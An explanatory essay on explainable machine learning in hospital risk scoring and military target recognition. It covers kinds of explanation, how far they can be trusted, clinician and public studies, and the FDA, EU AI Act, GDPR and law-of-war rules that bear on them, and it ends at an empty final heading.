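# Explainable machine learning in clinical medicine and military operations, and how far its outputs can be trusted

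## Opaque models and the kinds of explanation offered for them

Explainable machine learning is a field of computer science that tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. Machine learning means fitting a model to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Hospitals use such models to read scans, predict which patients will deteriorate and plan treatment. Armed forces use them to identify vehicles, people and buildings in imagery. In both settings, the person who receives an output often cannot follow how the model reached it, and a mistake can kill someone. Doctors, officers, regulators and ethicists have therefore asked for explanations, and researchers have developed many kinds, which vary greatly in value.

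In one hypothetical case, a hospital program gives a patient with pneumonia a score of 0.30, meaning an estimated 30% chance of dying during the stay. In another, a program in a military headquarters draws a box round a building in a drone image and labels it a military object, with a score of 0.90. Both programs are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend while a person formally decides. The doctor has to choose whether to send the patient to intensive care, and the officer whether to treat the building as a target, but neither is given a reason for the score.

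### What a learned model computes

The hospital program represents the patient as a list of numbers (age, temperature, laboratory values). The simplest kind of risk model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

risk = s(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the patient's values, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and s is a function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A clinician can read this model. If the weight on age is positive, greater age raises the score for every patient.

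A deep neural network, the usual kind of model for recognising images, repeats the weighted sum in many layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's results as its inputs, with a non-linear step in between. The effect of one weight on the output then depends on the other weights and on the particular patient or picture, so nobody can say what that weight means on its own. A computer, rather than a person, sets the weights. It compares the model's outputs with the known outcomes of past cases, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) write in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the result is often a complicated and unintuitive mathematical relationship between inputs and outputs. The largest current models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues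 that even full access to them may not reveal what caused a given output. A model is called opaque, or a black box, when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It applied if-then rules that people had written, and a doctor who doubted its advice could ask to see the rules it had used. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, MYCIN's builders Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected experts to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (2017) describes the explanations of such early systems as built on a trace of their inference steps. Each step in MYCIN's trace was a rule that a person had written and another person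 could read, whereas a neural network's trace can record every multiplication but contains only numbers.

### Three causes of opacity

Complexity is one of three reasons why a doctor or an officer may not understand how a model works. Hatherley (2023) takes this three-part division from the researcher Jenna Burrell in *Data over dialogue*, a thesis on AI in medicine.

One cause is secrecy. Somebody could describe the system and declines to. The vendor of the hospital score may call its method a trade secret, and an armed force may classify the images and sensors behind the flagged building. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), which uses the same division, attributes this kind of opacity to corporate or state self-protection and notes that it opens the way to deliberate deception. Cofone and Strandburg are sceptical of many trade-secrecy claims. The law tolerates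 trade secrets partly because rivals can usually work them out in time by examining the product. The outputs of a decision system are scattered over many separate people, though, so a rival has almost nothing to examine. And where a public body commissions a system made to order, the contract has already paid the developer for its research, which removes most of the commercial case for secrecy. (Their argument concerns trade secrets and does not settle when a military secret is legitimate.)

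Another cause is the user's lack of training. Hatherley compares such a user to a motorist who looks under the bonnet and does not understand what they see. A mechanic would understand it, so the remedy is to train the user or bring in a specialist.

Neither disclosure nor training removes the opacity that comes from a model's complexity. Hatherley calls this a "cognitive mismatch" between optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), which is mainly about military use, distinguishes two forms of it. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it but never will, because it has too many connections to inspect or because a retrained version replaces it within weeks. It is opaque in principle when no human is in a position to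 understand it, for example because nobody can say what its inner layers represent. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually every model trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways.

That strong claim is about how a system gets from input to output, but people can learn a good deal about the system without following those steps. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a developer can still disclose what the system is meant to achieve and what data went into it, and can measure how its errors fall across different groups. The developer also chose the type of model, and therefore how opaque it would be in this sense.

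### The kinds of explanation

The most direct alternative to an opaque model is an interpretable one, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The weighted sum above is an example, as is a short decision tree. Hatherley recounts a case in which Rich Caruana and colleagues built a system to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that it classed patients with asthma as low-risk because of a statistical misinterpretation. They chose an interpretable system built from rules over a neural network. They could have corrected the asthma error in the network too, but they worried that they would not know what else needed correcting in a model they could not read.

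Every other explanation of an output is post-hoc, meaning that a separate method, or the model itself, produces it after the fact. Such an explanation can be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computed. In an article that the thesis reprints, Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard warn that post-hoc methods only approximate that computation. The user then has to assess an uncertain explanation as well as an uncertain output.

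A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For the pneumonia patient, it might rank breathing rate first and age second. Some methods get these scores by running the model on many slightly altered copies of the case and fitting a simple model to the results. Researchers often draw the scores over an image as a heat map, also called a saliency map. The officer might see the trucks in the yard in red and the roof in blue. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that ordinary users may be content with a coarse map, while developers looking for faults may need a score for every pixel.

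A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would change the model's output. For example, a patient's risk score would fall below 0.20 if her blood oxygen were normal, or a program would not flag a building if the yard were empty. These statements describe the model, so they do not establish whether giving the patient oxygen would lower her actual risk of dying, which depends on her lungs.

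Some methods return a similar past case alongside the output. Hatherley and his co-authors imagine adding such a method to IDx-DR, a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from a photograph of the retina. The program would show the most similar retina on file next to its diagnosis, and the match might suggest what the program had detected. The clinician would still have to guess how the two retinas are alike.

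Language models can also write out reasons for their answers in ordinary sentences. These explanations are the easiest to read and look the most like what a colleague would give, but their fluency does not guarantee that they describe the computation that produced the answer.

Another kind of explanation is documentation, such as a "model card" or "datasheet", which records how a system performed in testing and what data its developers used. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) treats such documents as a way for developers to state what users may count on. The officer could learn from a datasheet that the training images all came from one region, but not why the program flagged this building.

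*When will the mist clear?* (2020), a survey of medical applications, also distinguishes between explaining how a model behaves in general and explaining a single inference. Attributions, heat maps, counterfactuals, similar cases and written reasons normally explain one output. Documentation describes the whole system, and an interpretable model does both. Researchers can sometimes combine explanations of single outputs to learn how a model behaves in general. Samek and Müller report a study of an image classifier that had won a well-known competition. The researchers sorted its heat maps for pictures of horses into clusters and found four strategies. One relied on the horse and its rider, another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two on a copyright tag found on many of the horse photographs. The competition's organisers and entrants had overlooked the tag for years.

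The most useful explanation also depends on who is asking. Samek and Müller expect a patient to want a simple explanation, such as that blood sugar is too high, and a doctor to want to know about the unusual relation between blood values. A regulator may care more about the patterns the model follows across all patients than about any individual patient.

### Explaining an output and showing that it is correct

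In the horse example, the heat map correctly showed that the model relied on the copyright tag, and the label "horse" was right, but the tag was no reason to call anything a horse. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard make the general point by distinguishing an explanation, which describes how a judgement came about, from a justification, which shows why it is a good judgement. They complain that the literature on explainable AI seldom separates the two and, when it does, focuses on explanation.

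A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong output, and a user can recognise a wrong output without knowing what caused it. "The score is low because the patient has asthma" could be a faithful account of the pneumonia model, but a doctor who sent the patient home for that reason might kill her. Wood and Rebera describe a system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator watches the footage, sees no weapon and dismisses the alert, but still does not know why the system produced it. Outputs are not always so easy to check. The officer can see the trucks but perhaps not what is inside the building, and no examination of one patient can confirm a 30% risk, because the score is compatible with her either living or dying.

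An explanation can be good evidence against a model, but a plausible one is much weaker evidence for it. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) describes medical models that scored well in validation for bad reasons. One predicted COVID-19 from technical artefacts on the scans, and others predicted cancer survival from patterns particular to each hospital. An explanation that exposed such a flaw would be a good reason to doubt the model. But Hatherley and his co-authors argue that when a program classes a woman as high-risk from a breast scan and highlights a region that seems relevant, a physician who disagrees has little reason to change her mind. The highlight shows where the model was sensitive, but not whether it was right about what is there.

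Physicians seem to notice the difference between explanation and justification in practice. *CheXplain* (2020) describes a tool for understanding AI analyses of medical images, designed together with physicians. During the design, the ideas shifted from explaining the model's workings towards supporting its result with outside information, and five of the finished tool's features were forms of justification. The paper recommends more explanation for radiologists, who analyse the images, and more justification for the referring physicians who use the findings. Other work does not separate the two. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) states that an explainable model can provide "sufficient justification of its decisions", which makes flaws and biases easier to find. It is reasonable to expect explanations to help people find flaws, but they can do so without justifying the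 model's decisions, because an explanation that fails to justify a decision can itself reveal a flaw.

MYCIN is the clearest example because there was little doubt that its explanations were faithful. The rules it displayed were the rules it had used. But William Clancey, who had worked on its explanations, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rules linking findings to diagnoses were compressed versions of underlying models of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge could support them. The explanation facility helped students surprisingly little when the Stanford group reused it in GUIDON, a tutoring program. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) responded to a similar shortcoming with a prototype that used causal rules and adapted its explanations to the user.

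### Reliance, trust and warranted trust

In experiments, reliance means acting on a system's output, as when a doctor moves a patient to intensive care because of a score. Overreliance is accepting the output when it is wrong, and automation bias is the general tendency to do so. Jacovi and Miller follow the philosopher Annette Baier in reserving "reliance" for inanimate things such as a stool, which can collapse under a person but cannot betray them. They prefer the word "trust" for AI systems because they think people attribute intentions to them, rightly or wrongly.

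On their account, a person trusts a model when she believes it can keep some "contract" and accepts being vulnerable if it fails. The contract might be that high scores go to the sickest patients, or that the model performs equally well for patients of different races. The contract has to be explicit, since someone may reasonably trust a model under one contract and distrust it under another. Trust also requires risk, so a study that asks people how far they trust a model when nothing is at stake measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

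Even trust that a model is "correct" can be limited to certain kinds of cases. Jacovi and Miller imagine a binary classifier that is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that it does better on some kinds of cases than on others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but the user can now tell when to trust it.

Trust in a model is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the model can do would change the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user won over by a polished interface. Polished interfaces and good models may well go together, since both cost money, but this user's trust would remain if the model got worse. They cite a study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. By this definition, a user can have unwarranted trust in an excellent model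 and will suffer no harm from it until the model changes. Distrust can also be warranted, and is then useful. The definition suggests a test, which is to measure users' trust before and after secretly making the model better or worse. If a hospital replaced the pneumonia model with a worse one and its doctors trusted the score just as much, little of their trust had been warranted.

Jacovi and Miller see two routes to warranted trust in a model. Extrinsic trust is based on the model's behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It is only as good as the evaluation behind it, which has to use cases like those the model will encounter in use. Intrinsic trust is based on the model's reasoning, which an explanation can show to the user. She must understand how the model really reasons, and that reasoning must match what she already takes to be sound. An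 unfaithful explanation cannot support intrinsic trust, however convincing it is, because it misrepresents the model's reasoning. A layperson who does not know what sound reasoning about pneumonia looks like cannot have intrinsic trust in even the simplest model, because he has no standard to compare its reasoning with.

An explanation that meets neither condition may still raise trust, in much the same way as the polished screen. Mathematical training does not fully protect against this. In one experiment that Jacovi and Miller cite, even data scientists with some mathematical understanding of the models were prone to unwarranted trust when they used interpretability tools.

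## Why medicine asks for explanations, and what its rules require

Doctors and ethicists want more from explanations than trust. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) sorts the arguments in 44 philosophical papers on medical decision-support systems. Seventeen argue that such systems must be explainable by default, through an interpretable model or a post-hoc method, though three of these accept only interpretable models. The other 27 reject a default requirement, although ten of them say the need for explanation depends on how the system is used.

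The count is weak evidence about who is right, and it depends on how one sorts the papers. Rueda, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue in *“Just” accuracy?* that procedural fairness demands explainability when hospitals allocate scarce resources. Freyer and colleagues place that paper among the 27, apparently because it calls for explainability in only one kind of decision. The arguments are more useful than the count. Most appeal to one of six purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

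### Six purposes

A doctor whose pneumonia patient looks well but has a score of 0.30 wants to know whether the score reflects something she missed or a mistake. A list of the program's inputs would help her. If the patient's drug history is missing, the list shows the gap, and no special method is needed. A feature attribution could also show that the score depends mostly on a temperature that a nurse mistyped, so a post-hoc explanation can be suitable here if it is faithful. In the papers that Freyer and colleagues reviewed, Verdicchio and Perin expect explanations to help doctors recognise unreliable suggestions, while Durán and Jongsma object that the explaining method adds its own uncertainty. Others fear that explanations will strengthen automation bias, which experiments would need to test.

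The doctor has to know what the output means before she can look for errors in it. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) describes programs that predict acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. A review of these programs found 44 definitions of the condition. Most of the developers claimed to follow the same international standard, but most of their versions left out urine output, which is the standard's best predictor of how patients will fare. Even a phrase such as "during 12 hours" can mean in each of twelve consecutive hours or over the whole period. A heat map or a set of feature scores cannot clear up this ambiguity, but the developer can by publishing the exact definition.

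Informed consent seems to require explanation, since a patient can hardly agree to something she does not understand, but people disagree about how much she has to understand. Supporters of requiring explanations by default argue that doctor and patient cannot decide together if neither of them understands the recommendation. Opponents reply that patients have never needed a complete causal account of their treatment, and that they can consent if they know the risks, the benefits and how the doctor will use the program. *Responsible use of AI and robotics in medicine*, a German-language article on ear, nose and throat medicine, similarly argues that one need not always understand how a system works but must understand why its use is justified.

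The opponents' reply seems adequate for the decision to use a program, but a choice between treatments needs more. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, suggest that a feature attribution may be enough for communicating a risk, whereas justifying an intervention takes a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. A patient who asks why she should go to intensive care needs to know what it would do for her. Hearing that her breathing rate raised the score does not tell her this, and neither does a post-hoc counterfactual, because it describes only the model. Patients' values matter too. If a program ranks cancer treatments by expected survival, a patient who cares more about staying at home should know this, and one sentence of documentation can tell her.

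Suppose next that a program passes over a patient for a donor kidney. To contest the decision, she has to know which facts counted against her and whether they were correct. A counterfactual explanation, such as "You would have received the kidney if your recorded heart function had been normal", suits this purpose well because it gives her a record to check. Anyone with access to the model can also test the statement by changing that entry and running the model again. But a model usually has many such counterfactuals, and a hospital could pick one that she can't dispute. Ploug and Holm, who oppose a default requirement, would give her broader information about the data, the likely biases, the system's performance and its part in the decision.

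Doctors also have to answer for what they do. Adams, another of the reviewed philosophers, holds that accountability in medicine requires giving reasons. Others warn of a responsibility gap, in which neither the developer nor the doctor can fairly be blamed for harm from relying on an opaque system. The gap may be real, but a post-hoc explanation would do little to close it, because it accounts for the program's output and does not justify the doctor's decision. To defend that decision, she would cite the patient's condition, evidence that the program performs well on similar patients, and perhaps a colleague's second opinion, which Kempt and Nagel recommend when doctor and program disagree. In later work, Kempt and colleagues argue that doctors must consider a beneficial system's advice but may depart from it if they give their own reasons.

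There is more agreement that explanations can help find bias while a system is under development. They can show developers that a model relies on something it should not, as the heat maps did with the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Once a hospital is using the system, an explanation of a single output is a poor way to detect bias. Bias is usually a difference between groups, so finding it requires comparing errors across many patients, and two of the reviewed papers call for regular audits for this reason. Da Silva adds that a post-hoc method might give a biased output a respectable justification. Such a method also cannot show who is missing from the data, though a datasheet could. Members of the public raised the problem of missing patients in a British study, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). They pointed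 out that only people who are well enough receive donor kidneys, so a kidney program would have little data on sicker people who might still benefit.

The last purpose is to learn from the model. Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, though many dispute this. They think the best reason for wanting explanations is to improve the care of future patients. Researchers would need to know causes to do that. If a feature attribution shows that a model gives unexpected weight to some blood value, researchers can investigate it, but the weight may reflect a mere correlation. Mattioli and Pelillo cite the philosophers Russo and Williamson, for whom a causal claim in medicine requires evidence of a mechanism as well as a statistical dependence. An attribution supplies no evidence of a mechanism in the body. Pierce and colleagues also doubt that machine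 learning could establish causes from clinical records alone, because researchers can almost never be certain that the records are complete and representative.

### What clinicians and the public prefer

For several of these purposes, documentation and test results would be more useful than a post-hoc explanation of a single output. Clinicians have tended to want both. For *What Clinicians Want*, an early study of their views, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm warning of cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians imagined a high-risk score for a patient who appeared generally well.

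The clinicians saw explanation chiefly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features had most influenced the output, both for the individual patient and across the population, and they counted a statement of the model's certainty as a kind of explanation. They liked seeing similar past cases for diagnosis, but not when time was short. None of them expected a perfect model, and they would accept a less accurate one if it was clear why it fell short. Whether they kept using a tool would depend heavily on whether it stayed accurate for their own patients. The researchers chose these ten clinicians partly for their familiarity with such tools, and the clinicians were discussing tools they had not used.

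Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, real explanations of models' predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. Each clinician read ten real cases with three explanations apiece. The first came from SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method. The second was a small decision tree that AraucanaXAI, another post-hoc method, built around the case. The third came from a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that represents how variables depend on one another. The clinicians preferred SHAP for its simplicity.

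They also agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. That is worrying, but it does not show that the explanations misled them, because no group worked without explanations. The correct predictions all came first, which could have built up the clinicians' confidence. The researchers defined a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and a clinician might reasonably have decided otherwise.

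The ratings are another reason to be cautious about preferences. Clinicians who found an explanation easy to understand generally also rated it as helpful for the decision, so they may have mistaken ease for help. Bergomi and colleagues also compared pairs of clinicians who had rated the same cases. No pair reached even moderate agreement on any method, so a hospital that chose its explanations by survey would satisfy only some of its staff.

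Patients and the public may instead put accuracy ahead of explanation in medical decisions. In February 2019, van der Veer and colleagues studied two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members who heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. The jurors chose between three automated systems. The first was less accurate than human experts but gave a full explanation, the second was as accurate as the experts and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching donor kidneys, but only nine chose it for recruitment and eight for criminal justice.

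The jurors reasoned that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis, and that a patient who gets a kidney mainly needs to know that there is a match. In recruitment and criminal justice, by contrast, they thought an explanation could help people improve their prospects. Still, some jurors worried about who would be responsible for a fatal error, and 13 of the 36 thought it at least fairly important for a kidney patient to receive an explanation. The comparison between medicine and the other fields is not entirely fair, because the medical witnesses included a patient and a charity worker who supported patients, while the witnesses for the other scenarios spoke for the systems' users.

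Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in seven studies of 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. On average, participants rated explainability as more than moderately important, even for a system that was 90% accurate. When they had to trade explainability against accuracy on a slider, they preferred accuracy. When the stakes were high, they rated explanations as more important but were also more willing to give them up for accuracy, though the second effect was very small in the largest sample. The instructions may have tilted the choice toward accuracy, since they defined it in terms of making fewer mistakes.

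People may still value explanations despite these results. In a survey of 170 physicians cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% preferred explainable AI, but they were not asked how much accuracy they would give up for it. In both studies of the public, participants had to choose between accuracy and explanation, and the jury organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear. That choice is unnecessary where a simple model performs as well as an opaque one. The findings are mainly evidence against a law that would guarantee explanations however much they reduced accuracy, and van der Veer and colleagues advise policymakers against such a rule. Neither American nor European law has adopted one for medical software.

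### The American rules

In the United States, the closest thing to a legal requirement for explanation is a condition that software must meet to be exempt from medical device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore from device oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one from 6 January, according to the transcript in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), published by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

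Exempt software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as laboratory results and clinical guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional, since software that advises patients still counts as a device. And it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

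A program that fails the last condition is still legal, but it remains a device that FDA can oversee. An opaque model can therefore reach American hospitals under FDA's device rules without giving doctors a basis they can review. A program that reads scans fails the first condition, so even a good explanation cannot exempt it.

FDA's idea of a "basis" is also broader than an account of the model's computation. The agency recommends that makers describe in plain language the program's purpose, intended patients, inputs, general method, underlying data and clinical validation results. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected values. It says doctors would benefit from seeing how the program applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. Most of this is documentation,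 and none of it requires a feature attribution. Makers may take another approach if the professional can still review the basis. The guidance is not binding, although the four conditions are law.

Time is the harder limit, because FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the last condition. It considers a professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation, and it expects automation bias to grow under time pressure. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that FDA has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical. The agency's examples give some idea. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it would regulate one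 that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. A pneumonia score used to send patients to intensive care looks closer to the second program. The Toronto clinicians wanted to see the important features partly because they had so little time, but in FDA's view a doctor in that position is unlikely to have time to review them properly.

In 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, jointly published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles for software that does count as a device. The regulators advise makers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when that is available. Like the decision-support guidance, the principles are recommendations.

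A separate federal rule does require disclosure, though it may not for much longer. ONC, the health department's technology office, certifies electronic record systems, and its *HTI-1 Final Rule* took effect on 11 March 2024. Under the rule, the developer of a certified system that supplies a predictive tool must also supply details about the tool, which ONC calls an "AI model card". Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reported that the aim was to let clinical users judge whether an algorithm is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Certified systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals, but the rule does not cover every tool a hospital runs. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes the duty as covering tools that come as part of certified software.

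In December 2025 the same office, now ASTP/ONC, proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove the model-card requirements altogether. Comments closed on 27 February 2026, and in late August the office still described the change as a proposal. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI and a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The lack of evidence that model cards help doctors is a fair challenge to anyone who would rely on documentation instead of explanations, because documentation helps only if somebody reads and uses it. It does not show that model cards are useless.

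### The European rules

The text of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as adopted in 2024, does not support two claims by researchers, who often describe European law as much stricter. Freyer and colleagues conclude that the Act obliges medical decision-support systems to use interpretable models or post-hoc methods. Bergomi and colleagues write that any AI system in clinical practice will have to explain its reasoning to users.

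Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer (here, the hospital) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which implies that not every system has to have that ability. A hospital might well be able to interpret a score of 0.30 if it knew what the score predicted, how well calibrated it was and for which patients.

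Freyer and colleagues quote Article 14 on human oversight from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which required the people overseeing a system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. The adopted article requires them to properly understand the relevant ones. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account when interpreting the output. It does not require an explanation of every output, though a maker may decide that an explanation is the easiest way to comply, and a regulator could insist on one where nobody could otherwise interpret the output.

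These duties do not apply yet. Among medical devices, they will cover only those that an outside body must assess before sale. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices.

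Article 86 of the Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, but most medical software falls outside it. The right applies to people significantly and adversely affected by a decision that the deployer based on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. Medical devices become high-risk by a different route, so a patient given a pneumonia score would usually have no claim under Article 86. Annex III does list systems for emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Someone disadvantaged by a decision based on one of these systems could demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation need not describe the model's internal workings.

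Data-protection law offers a better-established right to an explanation. In 2021, van der Veer and colleagues could still write that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentioned this right only in a non-binding recital. The Court of Justice changed that on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the court held to mean an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result, in effect a counterfactual explanation, could be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the authority or court,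 which would then weigh the competing interests.

That right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A doctor who weighs a score along with everything else she knows about the patient is not making such a decision. But in an earlier credit case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a hospital whose doctors almost always followed the pneumonia score might owe patients an explanation, even though a doctor formally made each decision.

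## Why armed forces are asked for explainable systems, and what their rules require

None of these European rights would help the people inside the building that the officer's program has flagged. The AI Act does not cover AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", though if a system has both military and civilian uses, the Act covers the civilian ones.

In war, the demand for explanation comes from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Its most detailed list of an attacker's duties is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Customary law binds every state, including these three, and its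 basic duties include telling civilians from combatants and taking precautions.

Several of the Protocol's duties require people to know things they may be unable to learn from an opaque model, although it gives nobody a right to an explanation of a computer's output. It matters who needs to know what, and when.

### What the duties require people to know

An attacker may target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under the Protocol, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The program's label, "military object", may mean only that the building resembles those that somebody marked as military in the training images. The officer has to know this before using the program, and the designer is the person who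 can tell him. The 44 definitions of kidney injury raise the same problem, and a heat map would not solve it in either case.

Article 50 adds that in case of doubt a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 has a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt. If the program is well calibrated, about one in ten buildings that score 0.90 is not military, and the treaty does not settle whether that counts as doubt. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the presumption only where substantial doubt remained after the commander's assessment. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to treat people and objects as protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

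An explanation can help the officer by creating doubt. Suppose the heat map shows that the program responded mainly to the trucks in the yard, and he knows that a food wholesaler in the town uses the same trucks. He now has a reason to hold back, which the score alone did not give him.

Article 57 requires anyone who plans or approves an attack to do "everything feasible" to check that the target is military, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Verifying a target means looking for evidence beyond the program's output, and an explanation that a computer derives from the same image is not a second source. A planner would learn more from the date of the image, any intercepted messages that also point to the building, and the program's record on similar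 buildings. The same article requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so the operator who guides the weapon needs live footage and a way to stop the attack.

Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". (The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.) The reviewers, usually lawyers advised by engineers, have to understand how the system behaves across the conditions it will meet. They would want to know how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, whether it performs worse at dusk, and what happens when an enemy tries to fool it. Explanations of single outputs help little with this unless somebody collects many of them and looks for a pattern, as researchers did with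 the horse photographs. If developers retrain a model every few weeks, as Wood and Rebera expect, the version in use may not be the one the reviewers examined. It is also disputed whether a program that only recommends targets is a weapon, means or method of warfare.

Reviewers may also have little time. A memo of 28 September 2026 from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That figure may have changed, since Hegseth later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be plenty to review a gun, but it would be enough for a learned model only if the developer had already done the tests the reviewers need.

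Articles 86 and 87 concern commanders. Superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that it was happening or about to happen, and did not do what they feasibly could to prevent or punish it. A crew can commit a breach by, for example, striking every flagged building without looking at the footage, though the program itself is not a subordinate and cannot commit one. Commanders therefore need to know how often the system is wrong and how their crews use it. A datasheet that reported frequent errors at night might count as information that should have warned them.

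After a strike harms civilians, investigators need to find out what the people involved knew and whether they acted reasonably on it. In Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed the February 2026 strike on an Iranian school, in which the role of AI, if any, was still unclear. He said investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

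The arms-law scholar Bonnie Docherty doubts that such responsibility can always be enforced. In evidence for an Irish parliamentary committee, previewed in the Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'*, she argued that it would be difficult to hold operators or companies accountable "for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand". This worry is strongest for a weapon that chooses its own targets. With a decision-support system, an investigator who doesn't understand the model can still judge whether an officer should have relied on it without being told its error rate.

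### How war differs from medicine

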